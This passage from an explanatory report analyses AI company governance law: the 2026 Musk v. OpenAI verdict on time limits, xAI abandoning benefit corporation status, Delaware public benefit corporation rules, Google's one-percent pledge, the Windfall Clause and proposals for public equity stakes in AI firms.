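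### From the first rulings to the verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a federal one on August 5 with 26 claims, about half of which Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed before trial. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that if Musk's donations had created a trust, she thought the balance of fairness would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs".

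The lawsuit produced information that the attorneys general's reviews did not. An OpenAI witness put the for-profit partnership's total profit cap "north of $250 billion", which is close to the leaked terms from 2023. According to the January ruling, the $92 billion limit on Microsoft's return consisted of up to $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for its 2021 investment and $60 billion for its 2023 investment.

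The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk had two remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and one against Microsoft for aiding the breach. Musk's side told jurors that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity's assets and become rich from them. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The defense said Musk had wanted a for-profit company too, as long as he controlled it. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk's family office had registered a company to serve as a for-profit version of OpenAI.

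On May 18 the nine jurors unanimously found, in less than two hours, that both claims were filed too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the case against all the defendants. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

The jurors did not go past the first question on the verdict form, so no one has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away its employees. *Daily Journal* reports that the jury found the claim against Microsoft was filed too late, while *Law360* reports that the jury did not need to reach that claim.

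### When the clock started

California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. For unjust enrichment it allows two. The time generally runs from when the plaintiff discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Because Musk filed on August 5, 2024, the trust claim was in time only if that date fell after early August 2021. OpenAI had changed in steps, which offered many possible dates:

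| Date | What happened | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk suspects that the other founders are tricking him | September 2020 |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a term sheet for the for-profit partnership | August 2021 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the partnership and the profit cap | March 2022 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | July 2022 |
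| September 2020 | Musk publicly criticizes Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 | September 2023 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization | October 2028 |

Only the 2023 investment was both late enough for the claim to be timely and early enough to explain a lawsuit in 2024. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until then, or that he could not have known of it earlier. *Daily Journal* reported that Musk's side said the 2023 deal had removed the profit caps. That overstates the change, since Microsoft's return was still capped, though the cap now rose every year.

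Musk had a fair argument about disclosure. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. In a March 2019 message, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", which made the change sound smaller than it was.

The evidence against Musk was still strong. When reporters covered the new partnership in March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In September 2020, almost a year before the cutoff date, he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". A plaintiff does not need to know every fact for the time limit to start running. OpenAI argued from California precedent that it is enough to learn facts that should raise suspicion and prompt an investigation.

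#### Too early and too late

That rule makes a gradual restructuring hard to challenge, because the time limit for suing can start running at the first visible step, when the case is weakest. If Musk had sued in March 2019, OpenAI could have answered that its nonprofit still controlled the business and would receive all profits above the caps, so nobody had lost anything yet. Musk would not have known about Brockman's notes, which came out only through the lawsuit. A judge might well have called the claim premature.

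OpenAI's motion argued both that Musk had known of the supposed transformation since 2017 and that it had never happened. Defendants may legitimately argue in the alternative, but a donor who is told in 2019 that no transformation has happened, and in 2024 that he has known of it for too long, never had a safe time to sue.

A donor may still be able to sue if the court treats each step as a new breach with its own time limit. Musk made his last payment in September 2020, and the defendants argued that OpenAI had spent the donations long before the three-year period began, so later deals could not have misused them. A donor can better protect the claim in advance by writing the conditions into a gift agreement and requiring the charity to report any change in its structure. Once a dispute begins, the two sides can also sign an agreement that pauses the time limit while they negotiate.

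#### A longer limit for the attorney general

California's attorney general also faces a time limit, but a longer one. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code lets the attorney general sue to enforce a charitable trust within ten years of when the claim arose. That period would end in March 2029 if counted from the announcement of the for-profit partnership in March 2019, and in January 2033 if counted from the terms Microsoft received in January 2023. The verdict does not bind the attorney general, because the state was not a party.

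The longer period suits an official who may learn of a transaction late, as with the partnership. It has little practical use here because Bonta has promised not to object to the recapitalization, and an attorney general who accepted the last step would have trouble persuading a court to undo the earlier ones.

### The money Musk asked for and the appeal

AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and wanted Altman removed from the board. He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Wazzan had testified for an hour, without the jury present, when the clerk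 announced the verdict.

A payment of that size would have helped the OpenAI Foundation less than it seems, because the Foundation has a 26 percent stake in OpenAI's business. If the business had paid all $134 billion and lost the same amount in value, that stake would have fallen by about $35 billion, leaving the Foundation a net gain of roughly $99 billion. That would still have been the largest transfer to the public in any of the cases so far, and the Foundation would have received it in cash.

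Musk also stood to gain because an order to unwind OpenAI's structure would have hurt xAI's main competitor. OpenAI based counterclaims on this, which the judge allowed to proceed in August 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reports that OpenAI accuses Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" that included a "sham bid" for its assets. Few people other than a wealthy rival could have paid for such a case, so a court that lets donors sue will sometimes have to hear rivals despite their motives.

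The day after the verdict, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling had been reported by late 2026. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date of discovery is a question of fact, which appeals courts rarely reopen. Even if Musk wins on timing, OpenAI could argue again that a donor in his position has no right to sue.

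The trial also covered only the first phase of the lawsuit. OpenAI's counterclaims and Musk's antitrust claims belong to a second phase, whose outcome does not depend on charity law or the profit cap. Swift (2026) thought the testimony had made the antitrust claims harder to prove, and quoted the judge as saying there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry".

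## xAI and the loss of public benefit status

Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). In May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI became an ordinary company, ending its legal commitment to the public. The change was not widely reported until 2025. Nevada law did not require xAI to get any official's approval for the change or to pay the public anything.

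xAI had not promised anyone a share of its profits, so the public lost no money it could have counted on. The case matters because OpenAI's business and Anthropic are also PBCs, under a Delaware law that is easier to leave than Nevada's.

### What xAI took on and gave up

xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The wording closely follows Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, which sets this general purpose for every such company. A company may add a specific benefit, such as improving human health, but The Decoder's report on xAI mentions only the general one.

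Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, described the benefit corporation as a form that allows a company to put its effect on society first. Nevada law allows this but does not require it. Directors must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment, but need not give any of them priority unless the company has said it will.

xAI also had to publish an annual report that measured its social and environmental performance against an independent body's standard. The company could do the measuring itself, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider had to. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes an investigation by CNBC, xAI never delivered a report. It may have missed only one. If its financial year matched the calendar year, the first report was normally due at the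 end of April 2024, a few weeks at most before xAI dropped the status.

To give up its benefit corporation status, xAI needed the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally had no vote. But its investors had little financial reason to object, since the change freed the company from duties that might have cost them money. Shareholders who oppose becoming a benefit corporation can make the company buy their shares at market value, but the benefit corporation law gives no such right to those who oppose giving up the status.

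A year after the change, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still described xAI as "a public benefit corporation", although the amendment had been on file with Nevada's secretary of state the whole time. CNBC took his description as a sign that even he did not know about the change.

A month after xAI dropped its public benefit status, it began running dozens of natural gas turbines at its data center in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later sued it over air pollution under the Clean Air Act, which applies to companies with or without that status. Keeping the status might not have stopped xAI from running the turbines, because the directors could have considered the local environment and approved them anyway.

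By 2025 xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In February 2026 it merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. xAI was no longer a benefit corporation by then. If it had been, a merger that ended that status would have needed another two-thirds vote of every class. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) identifies the parent as a Texas corporation and does not mention a public benefit. The AI business was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said its next name would be SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

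Blue Cross of California had to hand over about $3 billion when it stopped being a nonprofit, because it held its property for charitable purposes. A benefit corporation's property is ordinary business property, so the company can drop its benefit status without owing the public anything.

### What Delaware law requires

Delaware's rules are in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law. They are looser than Nevada's in most respects:

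| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general benefit to society and the environment | One or more specific benefits named in the charter |
| Report | Every year, to shareholders and the public | At least every two years, to shareholders |
| Outside standard for the report | Required | Optional |
| Who may sue | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class of shares, and some others | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million of stock in a listed company if that is less |
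| Vote to end the status | Two-thirds of every class | Majority of the voting stock |

Delaware requires a more specific purpose. The benefit must be a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on someone other than the shareholders, but it can still be very broad. Lévesque quotes Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

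Section 365 requires directors to balance this purpose against other interests, but limits that duty in two ways. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from the stated purpose. Courts must also treat directors as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

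Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with $1 billion of shares can cast the deciding vote on whether to spend money on the public purpose. Under OpenAI's stricter 2019 rules, only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The report to shareholders must set out the board's chosen objectives, its chosen standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance, but a charter can.

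Delaware also bars a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot move its property into one through a merger. A charity can own a PBC's shares, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

### The vote to leave

Delaware has lowered the vote needed to end PBC status since it created the form in 2013:

| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 to 2015 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not |
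| 2015 to July 2020 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| Since July 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

The first row comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, and the later changes come from Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The law firm gives the vote originally required to leave public benefit status as 90 percent, but the 2013 act set it at two-thirds.

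The 2020 amendment was meant to attract more companies. Most PBCs were private and closely held that year, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*. Before the amendment, shareholders who objected to a conversion could also demand that the company buy them out at fair value. This often deterred companies, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020).

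The same amendment made it easier for a company to give up public benefit status. A founder who controls more than half the votes can now end the status with the board's agreement and without any other shareholder's support. Under the 2013 rule, holders of nonvoting shares could have blocked this.

A company can still set stricter requirements in its charter, or give someone else a veto. OpenAI gave the OpenAI Foundation a veto by requiring its consent to any change in the mission.

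### If a PBC stopped sharing its profits

Suppose a publicly traded Delaware PBC is worth $200 billion and earns $10 billion a year. The purpose stated in its charter is wider access to the benefits of AI. It announces that it will pay 10 percent of its profits, or $1 billion a year, into a public fund. After three years, the board stops the payments.

The people the fund was helping could not sue, because the directors owe them no duty. The PBC law gives the attorney general no role either. If the fund is a charity, the attorney general can make sure it properly spends the $3 billion it has received, but cannot use that power to demand the fourth payment. The fund itself could sue if it had a contract for the payments, much as Kansas City's health foundation sued HCA, but an announcement would probably not be enough.

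That leaves shareholders, who could sue over the balancing duty as a group if they held at least $2 million of stock. If the company were private, they would need 2 percent of the shares, worth $4 billion. OpenAI is still private, and 2 percent of its shares would be worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Going public makes such a suit much easier to bring.

Few shareholders would have a financial reason to sue. Someone with exactly $2 million of stock would own 0.001 percent of the company, and their share of the money it saved by stopping would be $10,000 a year. A successful suit would cost them that $10,000 a year on top of their legal fees.

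The shareholders would also probably lose. The board could explain that it needed the money for research, and a court would accept that explanation if the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. If the shareholders won, the court would most likely order the board to decide again properly, and the board could then reach the same decision. Damages are unlikely because, in a suit on the company's behalf, they would go to the company, which lost nothing by keeping $1 billion a year. Delaware also lets a charter protect directors from personal liability for many breaches of duty, and since 2020 that protection has normally covered a failure to balance.

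Nevada's law would let more parties sue, including any single director, but it rules out damages against the company for failing to create a public benefit. If the company had broken the law without justification, a court could make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

The public would be better protected if the charter required the company to pay 10 percent of its profits to the fund. The directors would have a fixed rule to follow, and a shareholder could argue that they had broken it without having to show that they had balanced competing interests badly. But a majority of the voting stock could ordinarily remove the rule, and the fund's beneficiaries would still depend on shareholders to enforce it.

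### The first ruling on the balancing duty

Courts have had little chance to interpret the duty. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on public benefit corporations in July 2026, thirteen years after the form began, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

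*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accepted that the board committee that evaluated the deal was independent, but accused it of breaching its duties and the lenders of aiding the breach.

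Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price for shareholders, a rule known as the Revlon duty. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the court held that this duty does not apply to PBC directors and dismissed all the claims under section 365. It suggested that courts might examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, but did not explain what that would involve.

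The plaintiffs' case had gaps. Ervine notes on the DealLawyers.com blog that they objected to the search for other offers only over the shareholders' money and did not dispute how the committee had weighed the other interests. The law firm Akerman adds that the court repeatedly criticized them for not inspecting the company's records before suing. Minutes showing that directors had never discussed the public purpose would give a future plaintiff a stronger case.

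The ruling also has limits as a precedent. The court suggested that the claims would have failed even at an ordinary company because a separate Delaware law protects certain transactions, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*. The plaintiffs wanted more money for shareholders, and the court has yet to rule on a claim that directors neglected the public purpose. The same lenient test would protect directors against such a claim.

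### What the form is good for

The case for the PBC is that it protects directors who choose the public purpose. Suppose a company has decided to sell itself. One bidder offers $14 billion and would end its public programs, and another offers $12 billion and would keep them. An ordinary company's directors would generally have to take the $14 billion. A PBC's directors may take the lower bid if they weigh the choice properly and have no conflict of interest. Lawyers at Wachtell Lipton, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), say that directors in this position "can and must balance" the different interests.

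Some scholars consider the public benefit form nearly redundant, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Courts already defer to the business decisions of directors at ordinary companies, so a board can usually treat employees or neighbors well if it wants to. Directors can defend everyday decisions of this kind as good for the company in the long run, but they have less freedom when a public purpose openly costs shareholders money. In a 2010 case over the classified advertising site Craigslist, which Potter Anderson cites, a Delaware court held that directors who had chosen a for-profit company had to promote its value for the stockholders.

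The protection helps only while the directors want to use it, and in most companies the shareholders choose the directors. *Amoral Drift* describes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that in a company with many small shareholders, even those who dislike a bidder's plans may sell for the higher price, because each knows that their own decision will not determine whether the takeover succeeds. A PBC's board can reject the bid, but the bidder or impatient shareholders can then try to elect a new board.

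Hart and Zingales suggest stronger protections, such as shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added such protections to their PBC status. *Amoral Drift* doubts that even these will be enough, because much of the pressure at AI companies comes from employees and technology suppliers who hold a stake in future profits. The balancing duty is a weak defense against that pressure because the company's conduct affects its employees, so directors can count their interests on the same side as the shareholders'.

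## Google's one percent and the Windfall Clause

In 2004 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told prospective shareholders they intended to put about 1 percent of the company's equity and profits into philanthropy. No charter, contract or regulator required them to do so. Google later gave away large sums, but it chose the recipients and the timing, and it kept most of the money outside any charity. Researchers at Oxford later proposed a firmer promise called the Windfall Clause, a contract committing an AI company to give away part of any extreme profits it later earns. No AI company had announced signing one by December 2026. Some politicians now want the public to own shares in AI companies instead.

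### One percent "in some form"

Page and Brin wrote in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that they were setting up a Google Foundation and intended to give it employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". They hoped the foundation might one day have more impact on the world than Google itself.

Google settled the details in October 2005, as its vice president Sheryl Sandberg explained in *About Google.org* (2005):

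- **Equity:** Google would donate and invest the value of 3 million shares, 1 percent of those outstanding after its stock offering, over as long as 20 years.
- **Profit:** Google would donate and invest 1 percent of each year's profits.
- **First payments:** The Google Foundation would get $90 million in cash. Other projects under the name Google.org would get up to $175 million over three years.

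Google did not expect to give the foundation anything more "for the foreseeable future". The rest of the money could go to Google's own projects or to businesses with a social aim. Jacquelline Fuller of Google.org told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Google had found it better to keep most of the resources outside a foundation. When the change drew attention in February 2006, a spokesman told Search Engine Watch that Google had planned since its first annual report for the one percent to fund more than the foundation. The words "in some form" allowed this. But an attorney general can supervise only the $90 million that a charity received, because the rest was still company money.

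Google also paid in cash, not shares. The $90 million represented about 300,000 of the 3 million shares, techpartner.news reported, or roughly $300 each. Google's stock has since split two for one and then twenty for one, so those 300,000 shares would now be 12 million. At $200 a share, a price that Google's parent company Alphabet passed in 2025, they would be worth $2.4 billion. A foundation would probably have sold many of them over the years, as the California HealthCare Foundation did with its WellPoint shares, but it would have decided for itself when to sell.

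#### How much Google gave

Google's promised 1 percent of profits was a small sum at first. The company had earned $968 million in its first four quarters as a public company, so 1 percent came to about $9.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). NextBillion (2005) reported that 1 percent of profits matched the national average for corporate donations. The pledge of shares, worth roughly $900 million at the time, was more unusual.

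By early 2008 Google.org had made $75.4 million in grants, according to eWeek's *Google as Global Good Samaritan*. In 2009 Google gave $100 million plus gifts in kind, Nonprofit Quarterly (2010) reported. One percent of that year's $6.5 billion profit was $65 million, which left $35 million to count toward the shares. Around 2019 Google.org was granting more than $200 million a year, according to the Public Interest Registry, while 1 percent of Alphabet's 2019 profit was about $343 million.

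Google may have kept its word despite that gap, because it also counted investments and its own projects. It now reports $2 billion in cash giving and $7 billion in free advertising for nonprofits, but unsold advertising space costs Google far less than its list price. If the $2 billion covers everything since 2004, it is under half a percent of Google's profits, which totaled more than $400 billion by 2023. To tell whether Google kept its two commitments, we would need a year-by-year account that matched its spending to each.

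#### Who could have objected

Nobody outside Google could have forced it to keep its one percent pledge. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but a statement of intent misleads only if the speaker never meant it, and shareholders lose nothing when their company gives away less. Outside shareholders could not have outvoted management either, because after the offering executives and directors held 61.4 percent of the votes, including 37.6 percent held by Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The Google Foundation was the most natural plaintiff, but it would have had to sue the people who founded and funded it.

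### When American courts enforce a pledge

Courts ordinarily enforce bargains, in which each side gives something, but not promises to make a gift. Charitable pledges are a partial exception, and the best-known case is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had promised the college $5,000, payable after her death, for a fund in her name to educate students for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, then changed her mind. After she died, the college sued her estate for the remaining $4,000 and won. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial, which was enough to make a bargain.

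Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, describes two other ways a promise can be binding. A promise is binding if the person making it should expect others to act on it, they do act on it, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. A charitable pledge is binding even without proof that anyone acted on it.

States differ on whether a charitable pledge is binding when the charity has not acted in response to it. Iowa's supreme court held in 1974 that it can be, and made a telephone company honor a $15,000 pledge to a college. The highest court of Massachusetts refused in 1989 to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had only put the money in its budget. California and New York still look for some action in response to the pledge.

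Google's one percent would probably fail all of these tests. It was an intention, with no amount due to anyone on any date, and a charity that borrowed money in reliance on it would have had trouble showing that its reliance was reasonable.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to turn this kind of intention into an obligation to pay. OpenAI helped fund the work. A company that signs the clause owes nothing until its yearly profit before tax reaches a set fraction of world output. It then owes a percentage of each further dollar, and that percentage rises with profit, as with income tax. Because the threshold is tied to world output, it rises in proportion as the world economy grows.

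The rates below are the paper's illustration, and the dollar amounts assume current world output of about $120 trillion a year:

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

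Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent on the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20 percent on the last $800 billion, or $160 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, about 8.5 percent of its profit. On a profit of $5 trillion, it would owe about $771 billion, or 15 percent.

When the paper appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause, and Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of world output. Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, which would put it just over the first threshold, and it would owe about $130 million. Until its profits passed about $1.2 trillion, a company would owe less under the clause than under Google's old promise of 1 percent of all profits.

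The clause also differs from OpenAI's profit cap, which limited the total each investor could receive, however long that took. The clause applies to the whole company's profit each year and always leaves shareholders at least half of any extra profit.

### Whether directors may sign

Directors of an ordinary company may give away its money only if they can reasonably believe that the gift serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court must judge the decision by what the directors knew when they signed the clause. Their example is a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Given the world output then forecast for 2060, the clause would require it to pay $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year and multiplied by the 1 percent chance, those payments cost about $649 million at signing. That is some 60 percent more than the largest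 American corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. The comparison makes the clause look relatively more expensive than it is, because it sets a one-time cost against a single year's giving.

*The Windfall Clause* compares a promise to share windfall profits with the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. Zuckerberg eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them, over fifty times investors' valuation of the whole company earlier that year. The grant was lawful because it was reasonable when it was made.

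Delaware courts also ask whether a gift is reasonable in size, using the federal limit on corporate charitable deductions, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. They have been lenient, and once approved a museum donation that one side valued at 7 percent of the company's income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. Under the illustrative rates, a company would give less than 10 percent of its profit until it earned about $2.3 trillion a year.

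Time limits on lawsuits would help protect the clause. Shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge it, because payments under an existing contract do not restart that period. Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, and here the same kind of rule would protect the public's claim.

The argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now because it depends on the windfall being remote. For a company with a 10 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year, starting in ten years, the clause would cost about $60 billion at signing by the paper's method. A board could still approve it if it expected enough goodwill from staff and governments in return, but shareholders would have a serious case against it. The directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic would have more room to approve it.

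### Whether the promise would hold

The clause needs a party to whom the company owes the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor. They sketch several versions, including a fund run by experts and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The distributor could promise something in exchange, such as publicizing the company's generosity. This would be a small promise, but the college in *Allegheny* gave little more. If the distributor promised nothing, setting it up would count as acting in reliance on the pledge, even in California and New York. A court that enforced the pledge on this ground could still award less than the full amount, since section 90 lets it limit the remedy "as justice requires".

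The distributor might wait decades for its first payment, so it would have no money to hire lawyers for a dispute. Kansas City's health foundation could afford to sue HCA because the hospital sale had already endowed it. The paper suggests making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, but a deposit at signing would cover them more reliably.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any drafting would be good enough. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique, he argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for one year, against a contract that cost perhaps $10 million to write. At the illustrative rates and today's world output, the company would owe about $2 trillion, so it would spend at most that much to escape, which is still vastly more than the contract cost. A commenter replied that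 extra legal spending stops helping after a while. That is probably true in court, but less so for finding a loophole or lobbying to change the law.

#### Moving the profits

The clause could cover a parent company and all its subsidiaries, so moving profits between them would not reduce what the company owes. Moving the headquarters abroad would not end the contract, though it could make a judgment harder to collect.

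Selling the technology is a more serious problem. The paper's answer is that the sale price counts as profit, so shareholders gain nothing by selling for less than the technology is worth. But the rates apply to each year's profit separately, and a company can sell early. If it sold its models for $1 trillion before they earned much, it would owe 1 percent of $880 billion, or $8.8 billion. A buyer that had not signed the clause could then earn $2 trillion a year from them and owe nothing, while the original owner would have owed $170.8 billion a year. The buyer could therefore afford to pay the seller extra.

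The contract could forbid such a sale, but a court might not undo it. *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, a law student's essay on English law, points out that courts will not order a company to keep its promise if this means breaking a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. The distributor could claim damages, but a judge who thought the windfall was "remote speculation" would award none. A company on the verge of a windfall would therefore often be better off breaking its promise. The essay recommends a clause that pays in a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that money can't replace.

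Investors may prefer companies that have not signed the Windfall Clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a claim in shares, which could rank behind new investors' claims. Anthropic's share fund already holds stock, so it does not depend on a future payment.

#### Amendment and bankruptcy

The parties to a contract can change it by agreement. If the distributor were a charity, its right to the windfall would be a charitable asset, and its directors could release the company from its promise only for fair value. OpenAI's nonprofit had that protection in the 2025 recapitalization, but outsiders still could not tell whether the price was fair. The same doubt would arise if the company chose the distributor's directors.

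A company with a windfall is unlikely to go bankrupt, but an AI company could well go bankrupt before it earns one. The distributor would then be an ordinary unsecured creditor, and the judge might value its claim at close to nothing because it depends on profits the company never made. If the company was insolvent when it signed and received nothing of real value for its promise, creditors could ask the judge to cancel the clause. A rival could buy the models free of the clause, as Santa Clara County bought two of Verity's hospitals without their conditions, and earn the windfall itself.

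"The Windfall Clause" is "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause, and is meant mainly to start a discussion.

### Proposals for public ownership

A government that owned shares would not have to wait for a threshold or enforce a promise. Three versions were under discussion in the United States in 2026, and they differ in legal form:

| Proposal | Legal form | Who would hold the shares |
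|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Companies donate shares; OpenAI reportedly offered 1 to 5 percent of its own | A government fund |
| President Trump's plan | Not settled | The federal government, possibly through a fund |
| Senator Sanders's bill | One-time tax of 50 percent of a company's stock, payable in shares | A fund under an independent commission |

#### A donation

Sam Altman raised the idea of government stakes with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, and OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" in April 2026. In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had proposed donating a stake of 1 to 5 percent. Trump had said in June that the public could become partners in the AI companies. Anthropic was staying out of the plan at that point, according to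 Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

Until OpenAI transfers the shares, its offer is a pledge like Google's. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift and the OpenAI Foundation still held 26 percent, the Foundation's stake would fall to 24.7 percent, so about $11 billion of the gift would come from money the public already has a claim on.

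The government would also be regulating a company it partly owned, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that a government stake may appeal to the companies partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

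#### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a tax paid in company shares, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, so it would not need the companies' consent. It would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). The president would nominate seven commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Tom's Hardware reports that the commission would vote the public's shares, and so could block company decisions. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent a year would give each American about $1,000.

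A company with 1 billion shares would have to issue another billion to give the public half ownership, which would halve everyone else's percentage stakes. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund would also be diluted this way unless the law exempted them.

O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that if the US government simply took shares, the owners could demand compensation under the Constitution. Writing the transfer as a tax is a way around that problem, but the companies would almost certainly challenge it in court. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government ownership of any size and warns that it could lead to mass surveillance. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% support making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Congress is harder to persuade than the public, since Republicans were skeptical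 of the bill from the start.

People in other countries have proposed similar ideas. A senior official in South Korea's presidential office suggested paying a "citizen dividend" out of the AI industry's excess profits, and the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

A public fund would solve the enforcement problem because the state would already hold the shares, but it would not settle who benefits. A later Congress could spend the dividends on whatever it chose. When New York's legislature had control over the value of Empire Blue Cross, it put most of that value toward health workers' pay.

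## Anthropic's trust, share fund and founders' pledges

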